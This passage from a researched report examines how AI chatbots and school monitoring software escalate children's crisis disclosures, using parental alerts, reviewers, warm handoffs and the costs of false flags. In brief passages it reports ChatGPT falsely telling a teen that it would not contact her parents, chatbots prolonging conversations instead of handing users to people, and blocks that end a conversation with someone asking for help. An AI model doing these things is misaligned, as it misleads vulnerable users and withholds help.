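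At the end, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got the general advice, a difference small enough to be chance. The tailored group did rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale). This fits a wider pattern that Nepal and colleagues mention, in which programmes to encourage help-seeking improve people's attitudes but on average don't change what they do.

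The two trials don't flatly contradict each other. The Dutch researchers recorded clicks within minutes, while Koko asked about the following hours, so the Dutch trial would have missed anyone who took longer to decide. The Dutch researchers also asked both groups about their obstacles. If being asked helps, both groups benefited and comparing them couldn't reveal the effect. About a third of each group clicked, far more than the share of ordinary visitors who go on to the contact page. But the participants had volunteered for a study and finished it, and the last screen gave them only two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

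One trial found a modest increase in the use of crisis services, and the other found no immediate effect. Neither used a language model or focused on children. Cohen and colleagues, including Morris, tested another brief exercise as an alternative to simply showing young people a hotline. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* tested a chat-based planning exercise, which teenagers can do without making a call, with 51 people aged 14 to 18 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. The researchers divided them among three versions, with about 17 teenagers in each, too few to show with any confidence which worked best.

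The evidence is still good enough to justify adding a menu to a homework tool's notice, because it costs little and is unlikely to do harm. Koko's version used buttons and prewritten answers, so a company can copy it without sending the girl's message to a language model. A menu also requires her to reveal less than an open question about her feelings would, so it is easier to reconcile with the English standards that discourage products from drawing out personal disclosures.

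The options should come from children, since their obstacles may differ from those of Koko's users or Dutch adults. Neither trial's menu included the fear that asking for help will automatically involve a parent or carer, an obstacle listed by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026). For the girl, that may be the most important button. The reply she gets when she presses it has to be accurate for the service it recommends, because helplines differ in whom they tell.

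## How do escalation and warm handoff work in a chatbot, and how well?

A menu of obstacles might persuade the girl to contact Childline, but she would still have to do it herself while the adult who hurts her is downstairs. With escalation or a warm handoff, someone else makes the contact. Both depend on several steps in a row, and if one fails, she can end up as alone as if the chatbot had blocked her message.

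### From a flag to a person

If her homework tool had a complete system, her message at 10 p.m. on Saturday would lead to this:

1. The software flags the message, taking account of anything she wrote earlier.
2. The chatbot keeps the conversation open and asks whether she is safe right now.
3. It tells her who might hear about this and what they would learn.
4. A trained person reads the flagged messages and decides whether to act.
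5. That reviewer chooses someone who can help and who isn't the source of the danger.
6. The reviewer contacts that person and passes on what she wrote, when she wrote it and what she has been told.
7. The recipient confirms that they have read the message and are acting on it.
8. If nobody confirms within a set time, the reviewer tries the next person on a list, which ends with the emergency services.

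The chatbot tells the girl before it contacts anyone so that she can object. If it says that it may contact her family, she can answer that someone in her family is hurting her, and the reviewer can choose a teacher or the police instead. Without her answer, the reviewer has to guess whom to contact from a few lines of text.

Software can record that it delivered an email but not that anyone understood it, so confirmation is easy to leave out. Crisis centres in the 988 network have to check that help arrived, and a chatbot company could adopt the same rule.

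### What OpenAI has built

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts to parents, which work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the parent is notified if the teenager later unlinks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that an alert contains only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* reported that trained reviewers are involved before anything from a chat reaches a parent.

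The alerts first covered suicide and self-harm. In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It intends these notices to be narrow, so fiction, games, political discussion and general anger shouldn't trigger them. The ban still blocks the teenager, but at least a parent finds out. ChatGPT for Teens, announced in August, added alerts about eating disorders, which went live on 10 September.

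Trusted Contact, the feature for adults, follows the steps above more closely. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them directly. A trained team then reviews the case before any message goes out, according to FutureFive Australia. OpenAI aims to complete that review in under an hour. It admits that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

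Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that her team had held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts. The participants wanted to choose the recipient in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that software could replace a clinician trained to help a patient decide who that person should be.

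Few people may know about the feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been "good" but gave no numbers. When NPR's producer asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. In September, the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

The 13-year-old can't use Trusted Contact, because it is only for adults. It is also unavailable in ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. A teenager's alerts go to the linked parent or guardian, who may be the wrong person in this girl's case. She can't name an aunt or a teacher instead.

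OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It gave no baseline, so we can't tell from the figure whether it refers too many people or too few.

### Two alerts in 450 prompts

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the October assessment that rated the product an unacceptable risk, describes two tests of the parental alerts.

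In one test, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each to a parent account before sending the first message. They played four invented teenagers. One was suicidal and lived with an abusive father, one was injuring herself, and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one contained an explicit disclosure, but the parent accounts received no alerts.

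The other test took weeks and was done before the teen mode launched. Testers sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent account. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it.

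After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, also registered to a 13-year-old. Of these, 251 warranted a crisis resource. The testers again received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that subject. Neither included the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not repeat them as the testers continued on the same subjects.

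Common Sense Media concluded that ChatGPT's alerts to parents seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year could disclose a crisis for the first time without her parents being alerted.

#### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI disputes the findings. Its spokesperson Eric Porterfield said the researchers had not waited long enough for the account links to become active, which takes several hours, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active.

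OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it uses the delay to confirm the parent's identity, because a mistake could connect a teenager to the wrong adult or to someone dangerous. It said the delay applies only when the accounts are first linked. After that, it has committed to alerting parents within an hour.

Fowler (2026), writing from the testing side in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, replies that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests, and that alerts also failed to arrive well after the waiting period. Common Sense Media checked its accounts against the three hours OpenAI had mentioned and found that some had been linked for less time and others for longer. It doesn't break the accounts down further, so the number that should clearly have produced an alert could be small.

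OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the test on new accounts. It can't explain the results from the accounts that testers used for weeks, but those results are less damning than "two alerts in 450 prompts" sounds. Many of the prompts were about conditions for which OpenAI hadn't promised alerts, such as psychosis and depression, and a parent doesn't need a new email after every message. After the launch, the parent account promptly got one alert for each of the two subjects testers raised that OpenAI had promised to cover.

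The theory about account history also needs more testing. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they were also paid, while the new accounts were free. If any of the eating-disorder conversations on new accounts took place before 10 September, they could not have triggered an alert. Someone could separate these explanations by linking a group of accounts, waiting two days, filling half of them with ordinary homework questions, and then sending the same disclosure from each.

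ABC News noted that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, so mere hostility is unlikely to explain the rating. Until someone runs a cleaner test, a parent would be unwise to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that a child is all right.

#### Teenagers the alerts don't cover

The system can alert a parent only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, and either can unlink at any time. When the teen mode launched, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* warned that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

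Some young users are registered as adults. OpenAI has software that estimates a user's age and is supposed to move suspected teenagers into the teen mode. Testers spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about puberty and middle-school work, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

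### What the testers read in the chat

An alert may take an hour, and during that time the child has only the chatbot's replies. Common Sense Media compared the replies before and after the launch, using 201 mental health prompts that its psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource.

| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
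| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

The hotline figures look low partly because the prompts covered many conditions. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline in 88% of replies before the launch and 77% after. Clinicians who read the replies thought much of the content was sound and that some areas had improved. The newer replies were about half as long but used harder words.

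The questions a chatbot fails to ask matter most for escalation. In one prompt, a supposed teenager described a friend who had sent a picture of an injury, said goodbye and stopped answering. An adult would ask where the friend was. Without that answer, a reviewer who opened the conversation later wouldn't know where to send help.

A year earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) had criticised chatbots for ending replies with follow-up questions that prolonged the conversation. The two complaints are compatible because they concern different kinds of question. Asking "Are you hurt?" helps someone decide what to do next, but "Do you want to tell me more?" may only keep a teenager typing. ChatGPT for Teens had nearly stopped asking the useful questions but still offered to continue the conversation.

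The teen mode may not have caused these changes. OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, and Common Sense Media did not measure how closely different people agreed when scoring the replies.

Another exchange went wrong in a way that a company could fix fairly cheaply. On an account with parental alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents. A teenager who believed this and then learned that her mother had received an alert would have good reason never to confide in ChatGPT again. Someone with a violent parent might rely on the promise and be hurt.

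In the other exchange, a tester described not sleeping for three days and hearing voices, then claimed it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media wants companies to treat such a request as a warning sign. A child may have a good reason to ask, for example if a parent checks her device. The chatbot could explain how to hide the conversation from the screen while reviewers keep what they need for a limited time.

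### Why most flags are false

Serious risk is rare among chatbot users, so a company that alerted someone after every flag would frighten many families with false alarms.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users, 0.15% of whom are at risk, and its classifier flags 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate, quoted by Ajmani and colleagues, of the share of active ChatGPT users whose messages explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. The other two rates are assumptions.

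- People at risk: 1,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500. The classifier flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
- People not at risk: 998,500. The classifier flags 1% of them, or 9,985.
- All flags: 1,350 + 9,985 = 11,335. The share that is real is 1,350 ÷ 11,335, or about 12%.

So a classifier that is right about 99% of the people who are safe still produces roughly seven false flags for every real one.

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, the work takes about 1,890 hours a week, or 47 people working 40 hours each with no holidays. If the flags arrived evenly around the clock, there would be about 67 an hour, and the company would need around 11 reviewers working at any moment, with more on busy evenings. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Reviewing flags from all of them at these rates would take about 47,000 people, although for alerts OpenAI needs to review only users who have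 linked a parent or named a contact.

A better classifier would help a lot. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the people not at risk, it would produce about 1,000 false flags, 57% of all flags would be real, and reviewing all the flags would take about 390 hours. But a company usually reduces false flags by raising the classifier's threshold, which also makes it miss more people at risk. If detection fell to 70% as a result, the classifier would miss 450 people at risk instead of 150.

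The same rates are much easier to manage in one school. Among 1,000 pupils who use a homework tool every week, the classifier would raise about 11 flags, one or two of them real. A safeguarding lead could read them all in under two hours. Sending flags to schools therefore solves much of the staffing problem on weekdays, though a notice like EdChat's may wait until the next school day.

#### What a wrong flag costs

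The 12% figure alone isn't a reason for a company to flag less, because the harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the flag triggers.

| What the flag triggers | The 9,985 people flagged by mistake | The 1,350 people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A block | Lose the conversation and may avoid the subject in future | Lose the conversation when they are asking for help |
| A supportive reply with a route to help | Read a few sentences they didn't need | Learn where to go, but have to go there themselves |
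| A call to a parent | Lose some privacy, and may face an angry or frightened parent | Have an adult who can act, unless that adult is the danger |

A block does badly in both columns. Withholding a dangerous answer can still be right, but stopping the whole conversation gives the 1,350 nothing. A supportive reply does little harm when it is wrong, so a company can set a low threshold for it. But ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that did not warrant one, and Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see too many referrals will stop reading them before one matters.

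A call to a parent needs a much higher threshold, and a person should review the flag first. Suppose, again for illustration, that reviewers correctly dismiss 95% of the false flags and recognise 90% of the real ones. Each week, they would contact the families of 1,215 people at risk and about 500 who were not, so 71% of the calls would be justified. They would also dismiss the flags for 135 people in real danger, who would then depend on the chatbot's supportive reply.

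One classifier can support all of these responses if the company sets more than one threshold for its score. The company could add a helpline to the reply at a low threshold and send the conversation to a reviewer at a higher one, and only the reviewer could call somebody. The 150 people the classifier misses would get none of these responses, so the chatbot still needs to respond well to distress that no filter has flagged.

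### Products with people attached

Schools can buy services in which people do more of the work. The US company Alongside supplies an app with a chatbot for pupils' everyday problems that alerts school staff when messages suggest serious danger. Another US company, Sonar Mental Health, runs a texting service called Sonny. The company said in 2025 that its staff supervise the conversations and that AI suggests replies to the staff.

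The two designs would probably fail at different points. With Alongside, software has to flag the girl's message and someone at school has to read the alert. With Sonar, a person is already following the conversation and is more likely to notice a hint that a classifier would miss. But that person may have many conversations open and overlook it, and nobody can supervise chats outside working hours unless the company pays for the shift. Sonar's staff would also have to find someone near the girl, just as a crisis counsellor would. A school comparing the two should ask who is on duty at 10 p.m. on a Saturday and how many pupils each person is watching.

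A faster response is possible. When Common Sense Media's testers made similar explicit disclosures to AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. A call is better than an email in that the caller knows whether anyone picked up. These apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT. A teenager who chooses one is also more likely to be in distress, so a larger share of the apps' flags should be correct. Common Sense Media accepts that a product as large as ChatGPT may need a somewhat different mechanism.

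Common Sense Media's complaint that chatbots prolong conversations instead of handing users over to human care also covered Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The complaint is a year old, so it isn't a reliable guide to what Anthropic, Google and Meta offer now. Before allowing any of these chatbots, a school could ask the provider to explain who receives an alert about a pupil, how quickly, and what happens if that person doesn't respond.

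### The chatbot as a bridge

Many people won't accept a handoff the first time a chatbot offers it. Ajmani and colleagues found reasons for this reluctance in their December 2025 study of 53 adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. About a third had feared that a human would judge them, and about a quarter had not wanted to burden anyone. Another third had no professional or friend available at the time. More than half had never tried a helpline.

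The 60% who took a positive step afterwards include 22% who used a coping exercise, 20% who sought professional care and 18% who talked to a friend or relative. So 38% turned to another person. One user described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that kept them going until they could phone their therapist in the morning.

Ajmani and colleagues explain this with a theory of how people change their behaviour. Someone who confides in a chatbot has often begun to think about getting help but isn't ready to ask a person for it. A chatbot that only gives her a hotline number treats her as if she were ready. A "bridge conversation" prepares her by helping her choose one person, work out what to say and deal with whatever is stopping her. For example, the chatbot might say, "Let's figure out one person you could reach out to."

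For the girl, this could mean writing two sentences to show a teacher on Monday. It lets her go at her own pace and costs the company little. But she may be in danger before Monday, and Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that a bridge conversation may not be suitable when somebody needs to step in immediately. They also warn that the chatbot could replace the person it was supposed to lead her to. A company can watch for this by checking whether a user who keeps returning in crisis has told anyone yet.

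The results can't show that the chatbots caused those steps. The participants came through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, so they may have been unusually willing to seek help, and some would have phoned a friend anyway.

A longer conversation also collects more sensitive information. Ajmani and colleagues want companies to keep as little of it as possible, never train models on it and let users control how long it is kept. That conflicts somewhat with escalation, because the next helper needs to know what the girl wrote. A short summary that she can read and correct before the chatbot sends it would give the helper most of what they need. If she is in immediate danger, the reviewer shouldn't wait for her to approve the summary.

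### Which of these are warm handoffs

Companies and researchers sometimes use "warm handoff" much more loosely than crisis lines do. A button that opens a helpline's website is a referral, even if the chatbot introduces it kindly. Starting a chat with a counsellor who knows nothing about the earlier conversation is a cold transfer.

OpenAI's parental alerts and Trusted Contact bring in another person, which a link doesn't, but the recipient gets only a limited message and must then find the user, start a conversation and work out how serious things are. A parent who is asleep when an alert arrives at 11 p.m. might not read it until breakfast. A phone call from a teen mental health app comes closer to a warm handoff, particularly if the caller stays on the line until the parent is in the room with the child. An ordinary call that ends with "please check on her" leaves a gap between the end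 of the call and the parent reaching the child.

In a true warm handoff, a counsellor would join the girl's chat and check the summary with her: an adult at home is hurting her, she doesn't want to be alive, and he could overhear a phone call. The chatbot would stay until the counsellor had replied and she had answered. If no counsellor joined within a few minutes, it would tell her so, keep talking and have the reviewer try another service. A homework company probably can't staff this alone, but it could pay a crisis line to take its conversations if the line had enough people to answer them.

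The three studies described here don't show that a faster or warmer handoff saves lives. Common Sense Media tested whether alerts arrived for invented teenagers, so its tests can't show how an alert would affect a real teenager. Ajmani and colleagues asked real people what they did next but had no comparison group. The randomised trial on Koko counted how many people used a crisis service, but no human joined those chats, so it tested a better referral rather than a warm handoff.

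A useful trial could give every participant a helpline's contact details and offer half a counsellor in the same chat. Researchers would record how many participants reached a person and how long it took, then ask weeks later about self-harm, further care and whether home had become safer or more dangerous.

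## When does telling an adult put the child at greater risk?

If the girl's homework company alerts her parents, the alert may reach the adult who is hurting her. Late on a Saturday, with the girl upstairs, he would learn that she has told someone. Alerting only her mother isn't much safer, because she may show him the alert or ask him what it means. If the classifier scored what the girl wrote as self-harm, the alert might not mention the violence, but he could still go to her room and ask what else she had written.

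Alerts can also reveal a child's sexuality or gender identity, bring police to the door, or lead children to stop confiding. Much of the evidence comes from US schools, which for years have used software such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon to monitor what students type. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that about 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students. The software scans school devices and accounts day and night. Gaggle's staff look at a screenshot of anything it flags, then alert the school if they think it may be serious. If the danger seems imminent, they phone school officials. In the rare cases when nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

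### What parents do with an alert

Many parents say they respond kindly when they receive a warning. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues surveyed 217 US parents who had received an alert from MMGuardian, a paid app that monitors a child's phone. About 32% had not known that their child might be at risk. Parents commonly reported telling their child they loved them and talking with them to learn more, and 72% said the alert had brought them and their child closer.

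These parents had chosen to pay for monitoring and to answer a survey. The researchers didn't survey the children, and they excluded parents whom the alert hadn't worried. A father who hit his daughter after reading an alert would be unlikely to say so in a questionnaire. The results are a good reason to tell most parents about a suicide risk, especially since Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35 to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-injury had never told their parents. But the results don't show that telling this girl's parents would be safe.

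School staff can judge when to tell parents. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. In New Franklin, a small Missouri district, the technology director hesitated over a version of the monitoring program Bark that would show parents the alerts, because parents are sometimes "the biggest part of the issue" (The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*).

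A company could try to write that judgement into a rule, with suicide alerts going to parents and abuse alerts to the school. The girl's message would trigger both, so the company would also have to cancel the alert to parents whenever a child reports abuse at home. Even then, the rule would fail a child abused at home who writes that she wants to die but doesn't mention the abuse, because her parents would get the alert.

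### Outing a child

In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate for LGBTQ+ people told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, after hearing this and other complaints. In Vancouver, reporters found at least six students whom the software had potentially outed to school officials.

Surveys suggest that such cases are fairly widely known. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 1,129 high school students at monitored schools. Of these students, 12% said that monitoring had outed them or another student at their school, as did 18% of the LGBTQ+ students. The share actually outed by monitoring must be smaller, since hundreds of people may know about one case.

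In the group's 2022 survey, the figure for LGBTQ+ students was 29%. Gaggle and GoGuardian have since removed LGBTQ+ terms from the words they flag, according to EFF, a US digital rights group. That may have helped, although the two surveys may not be closely comparable. But it wouldn't have prevented the case in Durham, where the alert was about self-harm. If a child writes that she wants to die because her parents would hate her for being gay, anyone who receives that message learns that she is gay as well as that she is suicidal.

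### When the police arrive

A school that gets an alert at night may have nobody to send except the police. In the 2024 survey, 23% of teachers said that alerts outside school hours went to someone in public safety, such as local police, and 27% didn't know who received them. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion.

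The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes one such visit in Neosho, Missouri. A police flashlight woke a mother hours before dawn, and an officer at the door said he needed to check on her 16-year-old. She hadn't known the school's software monitored what her child typed. If an officer on a visit like this knew only about a suicide risk and questioned a girl in front of the man who hurts her, she might deny everything, as the young woman in the NSPCC's research did.

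The visit can also end in hospital. Officers in Polk County, Florida, said that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Florida's Baker Act allows authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. Boyd was speaking as an advocate, and some of the 72 hospitalisations may have saved lives.

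Little is known about how often these interventions do harm. In an essay for Time, researchers who had studied the software wrote that nobody documents how schools and police respond to alerts, whether the student gets care, or whether an encounter with police turns violent. Evidence that young people fear the consequences is easier to find. Burke and colleagues list fear of hospitalisation among the reasons young people don't tell their parents about suicidal thoughts.

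Police may also treat the child as a suspect. In Tennessee in 2023, the school monitoring software Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old's offensive joke about killing Mexicans. According to her mother, police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Her parents' lawsuit says they couldn't speak to her until the next day. She later told her mother, "I thought you hated me." Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. A filter for violent threats could also flag a disclosure of abuse, though it is very different from that joke, because an abused child may well write that she wants to kill the man who hurts her.

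### What pupils stop writing

Children change what they write once they know adults may read it. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a student named Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students found a workaround once they knew it was flagging them. A parent whose son had been the subject of an alert told the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) that he was now afraid to type anything.

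About half the students in the group's 2022 survey said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew someone was monitoring them. This doesn't show how many disclosures monitoring prevents, because some of those students may have told a friend instead and others may only have kept a joke to themselves. A school could learn more by comparing how many pupils approach its counsellors, and how many its software flags, before and after it tells pupils about the monitoring.

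Monitoring can also give a child a way to speak. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to communicate with staff, according to Susan Enfield, the district's former superintendent. The student knew that a particular staff member would read the messages. In Durham, a teacher who didn't know about the software promised confidentiality to a class, and Gaggle then passed on what one student had disclosed. For the girl, knowing who will read her message and what they will do probably matters more than whether someone can read it.

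### False alarms and lives saved

Monitoring companies rarely publish their error rates, so the best figures come from school districts. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring software Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, and over 200 of these false alarms came from homework. The software also wrongly flagged photography students' work as nudity and deleted it from their accounts.

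More than 400 alerts in Lawrence therefore concerned a real "issue", a much higher proportion than the 12% in the worked example of an unreviewed chatbot classifier. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gaggle's staff are supposed to screen flags before a school sees them, and an "issue" could be anything from bullying to a planned suicide. The Lawrence records also can't show how many students in danger the software missed, and the researchers writing in Time said no study had examined that question.

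Schools believe that the software has saved lives. Lawrence officials credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Tracy Clements, then a counsellor in Neosho, was sceptical until an alert suggested that a student was planning suicide. When she couldn't reach the parents by phone, she drove to the house and saw signs that the student might be about to act. Her story makes it hard to argue that the district should have switched the software off.

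Neosho averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon in 2020, then had none for four years. Chance may explain part of the drop, because schools tend to buy such software after an unusually bad period. Four years without a suicide would almost never happen by chance in a district that normally had two a year, but it would happen in about one in seven districts that normally had one every two years. Clements herself gives part of the credit to earlier community-wide work that taught students coping skills and told them where to find help.

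*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* provides the strongest statistical evidence in the software's favour. It compared 65 counties where schools had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and region.

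The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the researchers acknowledge that they can say little about cause. Districts that kept paying for Beacon may also have hired more counsellors. The size of the effect also raises some doubt, because county figures normally include young people whose schools don't use Beacon, and the software could have done little for them. GoGuardian (2025) nevertheless cites the result as part of a "proven track record", alongside its own estimate that Beacon has prevented physical harm to 18,623 students. Nobody can check this estimate without knowing what those students would have done if no alert had gone out.

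An alert can help only if someone has time to act on it. Vancouver pays Gaggle about $328,000 for three years, roughly the cost of one more counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 RAND report on this kind of software, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention at a school without enough counsellors. Owasso received nearly 1,000 Gaggle alerts in one school year, including 168 for harassment. That year, a nonbinary student at its high school died by suicide after relentless bullying, and federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment.

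The evidence shows that monitoring software finds some students in serious danger whom adults had missed and wrongly flags many others, but it is too limited to show whether the software reduces suicides.

### Who may keep a child's secret

To protect children, English schools tell their staff never to promise a child secrecy about abuse. Childline, for the same reason, keeps most such secrets if the child wants it to.

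Child protection staff think secrecy allows abuse to continue. A man who hurts a child depends on her silence and may have threatened her to get it, so her wish to tell nobody may come from him. He may be hurting a younger child too. A teacher usually knows only part of the story, and a social worker who also hears from a doctor and a neighbour may see a danger that none of them could see alone. It is also unfair to make a 13-year-old decide whether her family is investigated.

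The case for a confidential helpline rests on the children who would otherwise tell no one. Suppose that 100 children are being abused, that 20 of them would write to a service that reports everything, and that 60 would write to a confidential one. The first service brings 20 cases to the authorities. The second does better if more than 20 of its 60 children eventually agree to involve someone, and it gives the rest a person to talk to. These numbers are invented. A real comparison would require knowing how many children a reporting rule puts off, and how many of those who write to a confidential service a counsellor can persuade to involve someone. Even with good figures, supporters of the two services might disagree about whether an adult may knowingly leave a child in danger for weeks while the child decides.

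Some helplines, such as the Samaritans NYC hotline, won't send emergency services unless the caller agrees, even though that sometimes rules out a rescue. For a caller who fears the police or has had a terrible experience in hospital, that promise may be the only reason to call. The 988 hotline does sometimes send them without the caller's agreement. PBS News' *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) reports nearly 4,400 fewer youth suicides than projected in the two and a half years after 988 launched. But the study can't show whether 988 would have saved more or fewer people if it had made the same promise.

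Civil liberties groups object to searching everyone to find a few. Students in Lawrence sued their school district in August 2025, claiming that the district searches all students' expression "without any suspicion", according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Monitoring also burdens some children more than others. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 companies they examined said they monitored students around the clock, so a child whose only computer belongs to the school has little privacy even at home. Lawrence has stopped using Gaggle, but Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that it switched to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring.

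This objection is weaker against a homework chatbot that passes on an explicit plea for help, because the girl chose to write to it. But unless the chatbot told her first, she did not know who might see her message.

Parents who want to know argue that a company that withholds a suicide warning treats them all as suspects, although most would sit up all night with their child, make the house safer and take her to a doctor. Nobody else can do all of that on a Saturday, and Adam Raine's parents never got the chance to. But not all parents want software to look for the danger. In the 2024 survey, 42% would opt their child out of having algorithms use their data for safety purposes, and 45% would not. Many don't know that it happens. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, which used surveys from summer 2025, 87% of students but only half of parents said that the school monitored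 students' activity.

The parents' argument is convincing when a child has suicidal thoughts and nothing suggests danger at home. Once a child says that someone at home is hurting her, the child protection argument is stronger, and the people who need to know are those outside the household.

### Five safeguards, tried on the girl's message

The homework company could ask every pupil in September to choose a recipient. The girl might name an aunt or her form teacher, and her parents would not be the default. But she may have named her mother before the violence began, or with her stepfather watching. Some children have nobody to name. An aunt can visit, but she has no power to take the girl away, and she may phone the girl's mother first to ask what is going on. Pupils would need to be able to change their choice privately at any time, and the school would need a trained person as a backup.

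Alerting someone other than the parents when a child discloses abuse would help this girl the most. Alongside's school chatbot already does part of this. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, when the software detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. A student who says yes then picks from a short list that includes "worried about someone hurting me", and the system notifies school staff by email and text. The girl could use that option to report abuse, which a self-harm score leaves out.

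A school that receives an alert might still phone the child's parents, so the alert must clearly state that nobody should contact them yet. Alerting the school also fails if the person hurting the child works there and receives the alerts, so each alert also needs to go to someone outside the school, such as the council's social care service. Alerts don't help a child who isn't ready to mention the abuse.

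If the chatbot tells the girl first, she can object to a recipient, but she can also panic and take everything back. At Alongside, if a user says it was a false alarm, a member of the clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours to make sure. That is sensible protection against a frightened denial, but it could leave her waiting until late on Sunday. The chatbot's notice to her is also a risk if he picks up her laptop, so it should be easy to dismiss and should not repeat what she wrote. In an emergency, the company would have to send the alert even if she objected.

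To *share the least content needed*, the company has to know what each recipient will do with it. The girl's form teacher doesn't need her exact words or anything about her sexuality. But if the company sends only "possible risk of self-harm", a conscientious teacher will ring her parents, so the alert also has to include a warning that contacting them could put her in danger.

Making alerts more secure can slow the response to them. Vancouver's school district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents because the links to Gaggle's screenshots needed no password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It says the links must stay open until then so that staff who get a late-night alert on their phones can respond quickly. A company could reduce the damage from a leak by limiting the alert to a name, a level of urgency and a warning about whom not to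 call, and keeping the child's words behind a login.

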